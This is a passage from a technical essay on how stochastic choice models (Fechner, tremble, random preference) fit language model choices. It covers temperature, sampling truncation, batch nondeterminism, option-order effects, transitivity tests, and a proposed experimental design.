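Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) analyses this case using the "pivot token", the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. A model choosing between two brands of nappies might name its choice straight away on one run and only after some introductory text on another. The probabilities at the pivot token depend on everything the model has written before it, so they differ from run to run.

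Sun and Zhang prove that the probability of choosing an option is the average of its probabilities at the pivot token over all the texts that might come before it. They count only the probability on valid options at each pivot token, and their proof assumes a temperature of 1 and sampling from the full vocabulary. Suppose 80 per cent of the texts argue for A and lead to A with a probability of 99 per cent, while the rest argue for B and lead to A with a probability of 1 per cent. The model then chooses A on 79 per cent of runs, even though its choice is nearly certain once the preceding text is written.

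This resembles random preference, with each text corresponding to a temporary state of mind. The resemblance is only partial, because a text with arguments for A over B may imply nothing about C, and a different prompt may produce quite different arguments.

A model's final answer may not follow from the reasoning it writes first. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer as a heroin user. Offered $14 at once or $280 in 19 days, it wrote that it would prefer the $14 today, gave a reason, and then answered "LATER". In another problem, it was offered $47 at once or a larger sum later. It wrote almost the same argument for taking the $47 whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose the $47 in the first case and the $925 in the second. The final token can therefore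 add variation beyond that in the reasoning, as in the choice models that combine random preference with noise.

Temperature also stops working as a simple scale. In the next example, the first word of the reasoning fully determines the answer.

| First word | Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | Sure sum | 57% | 40% | 32% |
| "Growth" | Gamble | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| "Value" | Gamble | 14% | 20% | 23% |
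| "Average" | Gamble | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Total for the gamble | | 43% | 60% | 68% |

At a temperature of 1 the model chooses the gamble 60 per cent of the time. This share falls at 0.5 and rises at 2, because lowering the temperature favours the most common single opening, and the gamble's probability is split between three openings. The model's majority choice therefore depends on the temperature, which cannot happen under strict utility. If temperature were a simple noise scale, the share would rise to 69 per cent at 0.5 and fall to 55 per cent at 2.

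The formula works with each complete text treated as an option when the temperature is 1, because drawing tokens one at a time is then equivalent to drawing a whole text with its overall probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this fails at other temperatures, and calls the belief that it works there a common misconception.

Suppose the reasoning opens with "safety" 45 per cent of the time and always continues in the same way. It opens with "growth" 55 per cent of the time and continues in one of two equally likely ways. The three complete texts have probabilities of 45, 27.5 and 27.5 per cent. If halving the temperature squared the odds between complete texts, the two "growth" texts would fall to a combined 43 per cent. But the software applies the temperature to the first word before it reaches the continuations, so the share of "growth" rises to 60 per cent.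 *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the difference to the softmax formula, which rescales the probabilities at every step by an amount that depends on the text so far. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that scaling complete texts and scaling each token agree on the final token, so temperature remains an exact scale when the answer is a single token.

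### Truncated sampling and invalid answers

Software often removes unlikely tokens before the random draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Peeperkorn and colleagues kept the top 50 when generating stories, because text quality quickly deteriorates without such a limit. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Buchanan and Foster turned off top-p sampling because it breaks the softmax form.

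Suppose p is 0.95 and the only tokens that matter are A and B. Truncation keeps an option with a probability of 6 per cent but removes one with 4 per cent, so the model never chooses it. The model therefore never errs once the gap between the options exceeds a certain size, which cannot happen under strict utility. If the software applies the temperature first, a temperature of 0.4 raises a choice probability of 80 per cent to 97 per cent, and truncation then makes that choice certain. An experimenter who didn't know about the truncation might conclude that the model never makes mistakes on easy problems.

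A model may also output something that isn't one of the options, such as a refusal or a formatting mark. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of the probability to tokens other than the two labels. In such cases, the two-option formula applies to A's share of valid answers rather than to its raw frequency. Suppose A has 60 per cent of the probability, B has 15 per cent and the first word of a refusal has 25 per cent, so that A's share of valid answers is 80 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 81, 5 and 14 per cent, and A's share of valid answers rises to 94 per cent, as the formula predicts.

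Discarding refusals is riskier when the model reasons first. Suppose half of its reasoning texts focus on the danger and lead to the safer lottery, and the other half focus on the prize and lead to the gamble. If 40 per cent of the danger texts and none of the prize texts end in a refusal, discarding the refusals removes only danger texts from the mixture, and the safer lottery's share of the valid answers falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

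### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of 0 there is no random draw, but the same prompt sometimes still gives different answers. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If we keep only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if we add the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

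Rounding makes results vary only when the computer adds the same numbers in a different order. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users together, in batches of varying size, and that the order of addition can depend on the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is often the main cause of the variation users see. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't remove this variation, because the generator doesn't cause it.

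These rounding differences change the answer only when the two highest logits are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). For a one-token answer, this is like a Fechner model with very little noise. The differences have many more chances to matter in a long text, since one changed token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that even when the software always takes the top token, reasoning models' answers and accuracy change with batch size, the type and number of processors, and numerical precision.

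*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the same differences may also affect sampling at higher temperatures, because they shift the token probabilities. The effect on a one-token answer is probably small. A change of 0.01 in the logit gap would move a choice probability of 80 per cent by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give the same result whatever the batch, and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced throughput by about 62 per cent, a loss that another team later cut to about 34 per cent. Experimenters who use a commercial model usually can't choose such routines, so they should repeat their prompts even at a temperature of 0.

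### Option order, labels and wording

Some variation in a model's answers comes from changes to the prompt rather than from sampling. If an experimenter reorders the options, renames them or rewords the question, the model computes different logits. The change is the same each time she uses that prompt, so it looks like noise only when she pools answers to several versions of a question.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. They used 960 prompts, which varied the order of the options, the labels, the wording, the larger sum and the deadline by which the money had to arrive. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the larger sum 55 per cent of the time, as if it were almost indifferent. But it took the larger sum 94 per cent of the time when that option was listed second, and only 17 per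 cent when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 took the larger sum more than 90 per cent of the time in either order.

Each model answered each prompt once, so these figures are shares of prompts, not choice probabilities for any one prompt. Order accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's answers. The rest comes from sampling noise and other features of the prompts, and one answer per prompt isn't enough to separate them. To measure the sampling noise, an experimenter has to send the same prompt many times, or read the logits if the developer has released the model.

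Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 shows the problem more clearly. With deadlines of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger sum in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer at least 94 per cent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the model as "positionally polarized" rather than uncertain. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y hardly affected it, and changing the wording affected it moderately. Sensitivity to wording varied widely across the 30 models, some of which shifted by more than 20 percentage points between versions.

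Order effects also interfere with temperature. Suppose lottery a has a logit advantage of 1 over lottery b because of what it offers, and the lottery presented first gets a bonus of 2.

| Temperature | Prompt lists a first | Prompt lists a second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At a temperature of 0 the model has no sampling noise, but the answers pooled across the two orders look like coin tosses. Averaging the two percentages does not recover the preference at other temperatures either. At a temperature of 1 the average is 61 per cent, whereas an advantage of 1 without the bonus would give 73 per cent. Buchanan and Foster average the logit gaps instead. Lottery a's lead is 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, which averages to 1, the correct advantage. This works only if the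 bonus is the same in both orders.

An order effect can look like a violation of an axiom if an experimenter neither balances the order nor corrects for it. Suppose this model faces a common ratio problem in which the safer lottery has the same advantage of 1 in the original and scaled-down versions. The model will choose the safer lottery 95 per cent of the time if the prompt lists it first in the original version, and 27 per cent of the time if the prompt lists it second in the scaled-down version. The majority choice reverses, as it did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, although the model's utilities for the lotteries haven't changed.

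## Which specification fits language model choices

Most researchers have modeled language model choices with a Fechner-type model that gives each option one utility. It predicts well which of two options a language model will choose more often, but it is less reliable at predicting how often. On some tasks, a mixture of several rankings does better. None of the main studies has compared all three specifications.

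### One utility for each outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then fitted a Thurstone model. The utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next along a normal curve, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing a over b is

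p(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b))),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, takes the place of F.

The fitted utilities predicted test choices more accurately for larger language models. Larger models also had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues infer that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

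Later studies using the same method also report good fits. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), each of the 28 fitted models predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Autenrieth's *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 10,296 pairs and scored the fit by whether the predicted and observed probabilities were on the same side of one half.

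The share of majority choices that a specification predicts correctly isn't enough to show which specification fits. Suppose a language model has one fixed ranking and errs 20 per cent of the time on every pair, as a tremble model assumes. A Thurstone model that recovers the ranking will score 100 per cent, even if it predicts that the language model picks the higher-ranked option 55 per cent of the time in one pair and 99 per cent in another, when the true rate is 80 per cent in both.

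The low rate of cycles is more informative, but only about trembles. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of sets. With a constant error rate e and a true order of a, b, c, a cycle needs either a slip on a and c alone or slips on both of the other pairs. These have a combined probability of

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

A cycle rate below 1 per cent therefore allows an error rate of only about 1 per cent. Fechner noise can be much larger without producing cycles if most outcomes are far apart in utility, as they probably are in a list that includes both pets and legal rights. Random preference also predicts few cycles if its preference orders rank most pairs the same way.

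The Thurstone model is a Fechner model only when all the standard deviations are equal. Suppose a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model chooses a over b 92 per cent of the time, b over c 63 per cent, and a over c only 74 per cent. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least 92 per cent. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds. The triangle inequality also holds, because each draw of the three utilities gives a transitive order.

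### Choice probabilities without sampling error

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve answer without reasoning first. For the seven open-weight models (those available to download), they calculated the choice probabilities from the logits, so the probabilities contain no sampling noise. They corrected most of the results for option order by averaging logit gaps.

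The transitivity score is the share of sets of three options in which a model that mostly chose a over b and b over c also mostly chose a over c. Coin tosses would score 0.5, and the twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1.000. The lowest score, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, comes from 25 answers per prompt, so chance may have produced some of its cycles. Qwen 3 8B's score of 0.957 comes from logits rather than sampled answers, so its few cycles are real violations of weak stochastic transitivity, though perhaps tiny ones between options it is almost equally likely to choose.

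The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so each label should have had half of the probability. In the other, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original ones, and checked whether the odds between those two changed. Their index for this test is

2 / (1 + the factor by which the odds changed),

which equals 1 if the odds stay the same. For a single comparison, an index of 0.322 means that the odds changed by a factor of 2/0.322 − 1, or about five. The table shows six of the twelve models.

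| Model | Transitivity | Index for the third option | Equivalent change in odds | Share of the favoured label, identical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15-fold | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6-fold | 99.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2-fold | over 99.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0-fold | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6-fold | 87% |
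| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 58% |

Nine of the twelve models gave one of the two labels at least 95 per cent of the probability, on average, when the portfolios were identical.

A fivefold change in odds is hard to reconcile with any of the three specifications. Under strict utility, the odds cannot change at all. Under random preference, no order that respects dominance puts the worst portfolio first, so adding it should not affect the choice between the others. A tremble changes the odds because a random pick now has three options instead of two, but by a factor of at most 1.5. The extra option must have changed the utilities, or at least the logits that represent them.

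The index exaggerates the differences between models, however, because it depends on the size of the logit gaps. If a gap of 5 shrinks by a fifth, the odds change 2.7-fold and the index is 0.54, whereas the same proportional change to a gap of 0.2 gives an index of 0.98. For the same difference in expected return, Gemma 4's logits differ about 40 times as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama's good score may reflect only its weak preferences.

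All twelve models had a perfect score for respecting dominance. This score records only which option is likelier. A model that took the worse portfolio 40 per cent of the time would also have a perfect score, although random preference forbids even one such choice. A separate analysis of the seven open-weight models gives the sizes of the gaps:

| Kind of pair | Average gap in log-odds | Less likely option's share at that gap | Pairs decided by position |
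|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio dominates | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Equal fitted utility | 1.8 | 14% | 42% |

The last column shows how often the model favoured the same position after Buchanan and Foster swapped the portfolios. The shares in the third column are only a guide, since some models may have much weaker preferences than the average gap suggests. Even so, a constant tremble does not predict gaps that vary this much with the kind of pair. Fechner noise and random preference both predict fewer errors when one option dominates, so the figures do not distinguish between them.

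Buchanan and Foster also tested whether one utility function could explain the gaps across different prompts. Their function, the expected return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the seven open-weight models. But to estimate the function precisely, they had selected pairs with large, varied differences in return and risk. With pairs drawn at random from the same range of portfolios, it explained only 48 to 71 per cent. Because these gaps contain no sampling noise, the unexplained variation must come from a wrong utility function or from utilities that change between prompts. Wording alone can change the utilities. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated penalty for risk fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when a compact list replaced the full sentences.

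### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model's inconsistent choices come from several coherent rankings. They gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from four lists of 50 items, with these questions:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit
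- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

They used four wordings and both orders of the options, labelled the options with random letters, and repeated each prompt. Each list contains 19,600 sets of three items. In each set, they measured how far p(a,c) fell below the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c), a shortfall that strong stochastic transitivity forbids. They then subtracted the average shortfall that chance would produce if the model had only one ranking.

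The excess remained in separate analyses of each combination of wording and order. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). All these tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and most gave the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 simulated samples.

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture model. On each choice the language model draws one of up to five sets of utilities, where set k has probability π(k). It then either tosses a coin, with probability w(k), or follows strict utility:

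p(a,b) = the sum over k of π(k) × [w(k)/2 + (1 − w(k)) × F(u(a,k) − u(b,k))].

Here F is the logistic function. To test the model, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the missing choice frequencies. In most cases the model did at least as well as a single set of utilities, with or without the coin toss. The improvement was largest for half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

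They also estimated the effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but two used 90 and 10 per cent of the time count as only 1.4.

| Model and task | Excess shortfall, percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, car dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, car dilemmas | 2.6 | 3.86 |
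| Gemma 4 31B, car dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, cities | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, cities | 0.02 | 1.11 |

Some of the rankings are easy to interpret. In the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's single ranking favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. For cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking places Denver 41st, but two of its other rankings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, place it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest city, so this looks more like uncertainty about a fact than a difference in values.

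Some of the counts are uncertain. Four of the 28 fits failed the convergence checks, so the search may not have settled on a reliable answer. These were DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B on jokes, Qwen 2.5 14B on the car dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. Counts close to the limit of five are also doubtful, because the method recovered five rankings less accurately when Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data. They explain the small improvement on cities and jokes by saying that the models had nearly a single ranking, but most of the models had an effective number of rankings above 1.6 on each of these tasks.

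The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. A model with one set of utilities satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without a coin toss. But OLMo 3 7B has one of the largest excesses of violations on half-lives, where the fitted mixture has just one ranking.

### Order, wording and the null model

A simple preference for one position could explain some of these violations. When Chawla and colleagues fixed the order, they listed the lower-numbered item either always first or always second, so lower-numbered items received any position bonus in every comparison.

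Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3, the item listed first gets a bonus of 2, and the noise is logistic with a scale of 1.

| Choice | Lower number always first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 over item 2 | 62% | 33% |
| Item 2 over item 3 | 62% | 33% |
| Item 1 over item 3 | 27% | 14% |

With a fixed order, the majority choices form a cycle even though the utilities never change. Averaging over the two orders removes the cycle. If the bonus is constant, the averaged probability still depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, so a Fechner chooser will satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

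Chawla and colleagues' main test pools both orders and four wordings, and it rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases. But if each wording produced a different ranking, the pooled answers would look like a mixture even if the model had only one ranking for each prompt. The fitted mixtures use the same pooled answers, so some of their rankings may reflect particular wordings. A cleaner test would fix the wording and average the two orders.

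To calculate what chance would produce in this test, they used each item's average win rate against all the others instead of estimating utilities, and assumed that the probability of choosing a over b depends only on the difference between their average win rates. This further approximation is reasonable if the utilities are close together, but if they are spread out, average win rates compress the differences at the top and bottom of the list.

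For example, suppose that a has a utility of 10, b has a utility of 8, and 48 other items have utilities between −1 and 1. With logistic noise, a language model chooses a over b 88 per cent of the time. But a and b both almost always beat the other 48, so their average win rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points. If two of the 48 had the same difference in win rates, their utilities would be almost equal, and the language model would choose the better one about 52 per cent of the time. Most pairs with such a small difference are among the 48, so the null model would predict about 52 per cent for a and b too.

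The simulated samples then have the wrong amount of random variation, so the test may reject a true Fechner model too often or too rarely. The utilities in these data could well be widely spread, since Denver's scores in DeepSeek-R1's different rankings differ by about 25 units, and a gap of 5 already means a choice probability above 99 per cent. Researchers could check the test on artificial choices from a Fechner model with such utilities. The excesses of 7 to 9 points are probably harder to attribute to this problem than those of 1 or 2.

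### What a rejection would exclude

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if the noise on each option is independent and identically distributed. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it, but they define the models with this kind of noise. Rejecting strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out every Fechner model with a single set of utilities, and also a tremble model with one ranking and one error rate. It does not rule out the wider class of random utility models, which includes random preference. It doesn't even rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others.

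The mixture that predicted best is close to random preference with a tremble. If the utility gaps within each ranking are large, F is nearly 0 or 1, and the language model draws a ranking and follows it except when it trembles and tosses a coin. If the gaps are small, the mixture also includes Fechner noise, like the combined models that Bhatia and Loomes studied. Chawla and colleagues did not fit a version without Fechner noise, so their comparison supports using several rankings rather than one but does not show that pure random preference is enough.

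They also don't report a test of the triangle inequality. Their mixture always satisfies it, even with the coin toss and the logistic noise, so no number of rankings could explain choices that violated it. The existing results therefore don't establish whether some language models are genuinely intransitive.

Birnbaum's objection that repeated answers may not be independent matters less for language models. If each prompt starts a new session, the model has no earlier answers to remember, so it is safer to analyse choice proportions alone. But, as with people, the proportions alone can't identify the mixture. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no separate evidence for their rankings, and suggest looking for the rankings in models' written reasoning or internal activity.

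### Temperature and reasoning

When the answer is a single token, changing the temperature only confirms how the software works. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an assessment of each option and then choose based on these assessments. In one task they chose which insurance claims to investigate, and in the other they chose between gambles on urns, some with uncertain contents. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, from menus of two to four options.

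Helzner fitted strict utility with expected utilities and estimated a sensitivity α, which is the reciprocal of the noise scale. A high α means that choices closely follow the fitted utilities. He found a temperature effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. For GPT-4o on insurance claims, α fell by about 25 for each unit of temperature, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 52. For Claude on the same task he found no clear trend:

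| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimated α | 71 | 53 | 73 | 71 | 55 |

Helzner warns that this experiment could reliably detect only a fall in α of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so temperature may have affected Claude as much as GPT-4o. But the estimates do count against the stronger hypothesis that temperature is simply the noise scale. If it were, α would be inversely proportional to temperature and would fall to a fifth of its value between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Each estimate is uncertain by roughly a quarter in either direction, so a fall that large should have been obvious.

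The figure at a temperature of 0 suggests why it did not appear. With almost no sampling noise, α should be enormous if the fitted utilities are right, but it was about the same as at 0.8. Suppose a language model always gives the same answer to a given problem, but the fitted utilities predict only 85 per cent of its answers. The other 15 per cent will look like noise at every temperature. Much of what Helzner's model treats as noise may therefore be consistent behaviour that expected utility, as he fitted it, does not describe. He also varied the temperature for both stages, so the assessments complicate the test.

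Reasoning does not clearly make choices fit one ranking better. Chawla and colleagues included models that reason before they answer, and read only the final choice. The excess shortfall was 1 to 3 points for GPT-OSS 20B but 6 to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B, which had the largest excess of any model on jokes, cities and car dilemmas. Buchanan and Foster told four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. Their choices became more sharply determined by return and risk, but the effect of position also grew:

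| Model | Bonus for the first option, direct answer | Bonus after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 |

The negative figure means Qwen favoured the second option after reasoning. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest reasoning models.

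### A design that would separate the three

A researcher could separate the specifications by giving one language model three kinds of problem with the same wording. Dominance pairs would offer two lotteries that differ only in a slightly larger prize. Common ratio pairs would offer a safer and a riskier lottery, then divide both winning probabilities by four. Triples would offer every pair from a set of three lotteries. Suppose the model chooses the safer lottery 80 per cent of the time in the original common ratio problem, and also chooses a over b and b over c 80 per cent of the time. The specifications then predict:

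| Choice | Tremble | Strict utility | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse lottery in a dominance pair | 20% | just under 50% | 0% |
| Safer lottery after dividing by four | 80% | 59% | 80% |
| a over c | 80% | 94% | 60% to 100% |

The middle row assumes expected utility theory, so a language model that distorts probabilities could give a misleading result there. The dominance pairs assume only that more money is better, and the triples assume only transitivity. Other Fechner models would predict a probability of at least 80 per cent for choosing a over c.

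About 400 answers to each problem, half with the options in each order, would usually be enough. If the model never chose the worse lottery in 400 answers, its true rate of choosing it would probably be below 1 per cent. For a triple with choice probabilities near 80 per cent, the standard error of p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) would be about 0.035, so a value of 1.1 would be nearly three standard errors above the limit of 1.

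The researcher should average the two orders for these tests but also report them separately. Suppose a language model picks whichever option comes first 20 per cent of the time and otherwise follows a fixed ranking. Averaged over both orders, its answers look exactly like a tremble with w = 0.2. But its error rate is 20 per cent when the worse option comes first and zero when it comes second, whereas a true tremble would produce a rate of 10 per cent in both orders. The coin toss in Chawla and colleagues' mixture could therefore partly represent choices made by position.

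Repeating the whole experiment at temperatures such as 0.5, 1 and 2 would add a further test. Under expected utility with strict utility, halving both winning probabilities has the same effect as doubling the temperature, since each halves the utility gap relative to the noise. A model that chooses the safer lottery 80 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 should do so 67 per cent of the time after either change. For one-token answers, the software fixes the effect of temperature, so the researcher can read the logits and check whether the gap between them falls by half when the winning probabilities do. If the gap stays the same, the choices match the other two specifications. If it changes sign after correction for order, the model's majority preference has reversed, which none of the three specifications allows under expected utility.

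When the language model reasons before answering, the researcher has to estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers at each temperature. She should then fit all three specifications to the same answers, adding a tremble to the Fechner and random preference models so that a few dominated choices do not decide the result. She should compare the specifications by how well they predict answers to problems left out of the fitting, because any flexible specification can predict more answers to a problem it was fitted to, even if it is wrong about how choices in different problems are related.

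## What a good fit would and would not show

Suppose strict utility, with a single utility for each option and little noise, predicts a language model's choices very well in this experiment. That would not establish that the model has definite preferences, or that it follows them more reliably than another model or people do.

### Noise that the user sets

Researchers often estimate how confident a language model is in a statement by asking about it many times. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, they infer that it is about 95 per cent confident. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise an objection that runs as follows:

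- If a language model has degrees of confidence, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) must determine them.
- How often the model repeats an answer depends partly on the temperature, which the user chooses.
- The spread of its answers is therefore not a reliable sign of its confidence.

The argument works equally well for strength of preference. Suppose that one unit of utility is worth k logits in a particular model. When the answer is a single token, the odds of choosing a over b are

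e^(k × (U(a) − U(b))/T),

where U is utility and T is the temperature. Someone who sees only the choices can estimate the ratio k/T but not k itself. A model with k = 2 at a temperature of 1 makes the same choices as one with the same utilities and k = 1 at a temperature of 0.5. If a researcher calls one model "less noisy" than another, she may be describing a setting. Keeling and Street add that top-p sampling with p close to 0 would make almost any model look highly consistent.

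Keeling and Street also offer a reply, which is that developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, so sampling at that temperature with top-p set to 1 leaves the trained probabilities intact. They accept that this removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect the model's confidence, even at those settings. The same difficulty applies to preferences, because training on text adjusts a token's probability to match how often it comes next, which is not obviously a measure of how much the model prefers the option the token stands for.

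The researcher has a stronger reply if she can read the logits. The software computes them before it applies the temperature, so the gap between two logits depends only on the model and the prompt. If she can only sample answers but knows the temperature, she can multiply her estimate of k/T by T, as Buchanan and Foster do for commercial models. The sign of the gap shows which option the model prefers, and it is the same at every temperature.

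Not every measure of consistency has this advantage. In the table, a model prefers a to b by a logit gap of 1. When both options are identical, it favours one label by a gap of 2. Adding a worse third option changes the gap between the original two by 1. Buchanan and Foster's two indices, which equal 1 for a perfectly consistent model, would then be:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
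| Preferred option | a | a | a |
| How often the model chooses a over b | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| Index for identical options | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Index for the third option | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1 throughout. Their scores for transitivity and dominance would be the same at any other temperature, apart from sampling error, but the low scores for identical options and third options would rise or fall with it.

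This reply applies only to single-token answers. When a model reasons before it answers, even its majority choice can change with the temperature, so the researcher has to report preferences at a particular temperature.

### When sampling error disappears

An experimenter who finds that a person's choices violate the axioms can always wonder whether more repetitions would have removed the violation. This doubt doesn't apply to choice probabilities calculated from logits, because they contain no sampling noise. One could go further and argue that every departure from the axioms is a genuine inconsistency, since it will recur whenever someone uses the same prompts.

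If any repeatable departure from the theory counts as inconsistency, every language model is inconsistent. Suppose expected utility theory implies that a logit gap of 2.00 should fall to 0.50 when both winning probabilities are divided by four, but it actually falls to 0.51. The difference is real and repeatable, but nobody would call the model irrational because of it. A significance test can't settle whether the difference matters, because it is designed to rule out chance, and chance plays no part here. The researcher has to decide how large a departure matters.

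She also has to decide which features of a prompt should affect the choice. The prizes and probabilities should and the order of the options should not, but other cases are harder. Keeling and Street point out that a model may give different probabilities to "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and they think favoring either wording would be arbitrary. But in conversation the longer question can suggest doubt, so a listener might reasonably answer it with less confidence. Similarly, a poor third portfolio is irrelevant under utility theory, but an investor could learn something from it about what else the market offers.

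The distinction between noise and inconsistency therefore still holds, but it depends on a judgement about prompts. Suppose a researcher writes many versions of a question that she considers equivalent. Across these versions, the logit gap in favour of the safer lottery is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The gap is negative in about 31 per cent of them, which means the model prefers the riskier lottery in those cases. She could interpret the same logits in two ways. She could treat wording as a source of noise around a stable preference for safety, much as a Fechner model treats passing influences on a person. Or she could require a coherent chooser to give the same answer to equivalent questions, and count the reversals as inconsistency.

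If she treats wording as noise, her prompts become a sample of all the wordings she might have used, which introduces sampling error again. She can reduce this error by trying more wordings, but not by repeating each one more often. Even if she knows every logit exactly, the standard error of the average gap is 0.71 with eight wordings and 0.14 with 200.

Experimenters make a similar judgement about people, but they can't see some of the influences on people's choices. A researcher who runs an open-weight model knows everything in the prompt because she wrote it. She may not know why a particular word shifts the logits, but she can change the word and measure the shift.

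### What separate calls leave out

Separate calls to a language model give independent answers, as long as the provider doesn't alter the model or its settings during the experiment. Researchers who study people have to assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, an assumption Birnbaum disputes.

But when the calls are independent, only the choice proportions carry information. Two explanations that imply the same choice probabilities will therefore fit equally well, however many calls the researcher makes.

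When each answer comes from a separate call, a mixture of coherent preferences is indistinguishable from a fixed table of probabilities with no preferences behind it. Suppose one chooser follows the order a, b, c half the time and c, b, a the other half, while another has no preferences and tosses a coin. Both choose each option half the time from every pair. If the first chooser kept one order for a whole sitting, she would choose both a over b and b over c in half of the sittings, compared with a quarter for the coin-tosser. In separate calls, she would draw a new order for each answer, so her figure would also be a quarter.

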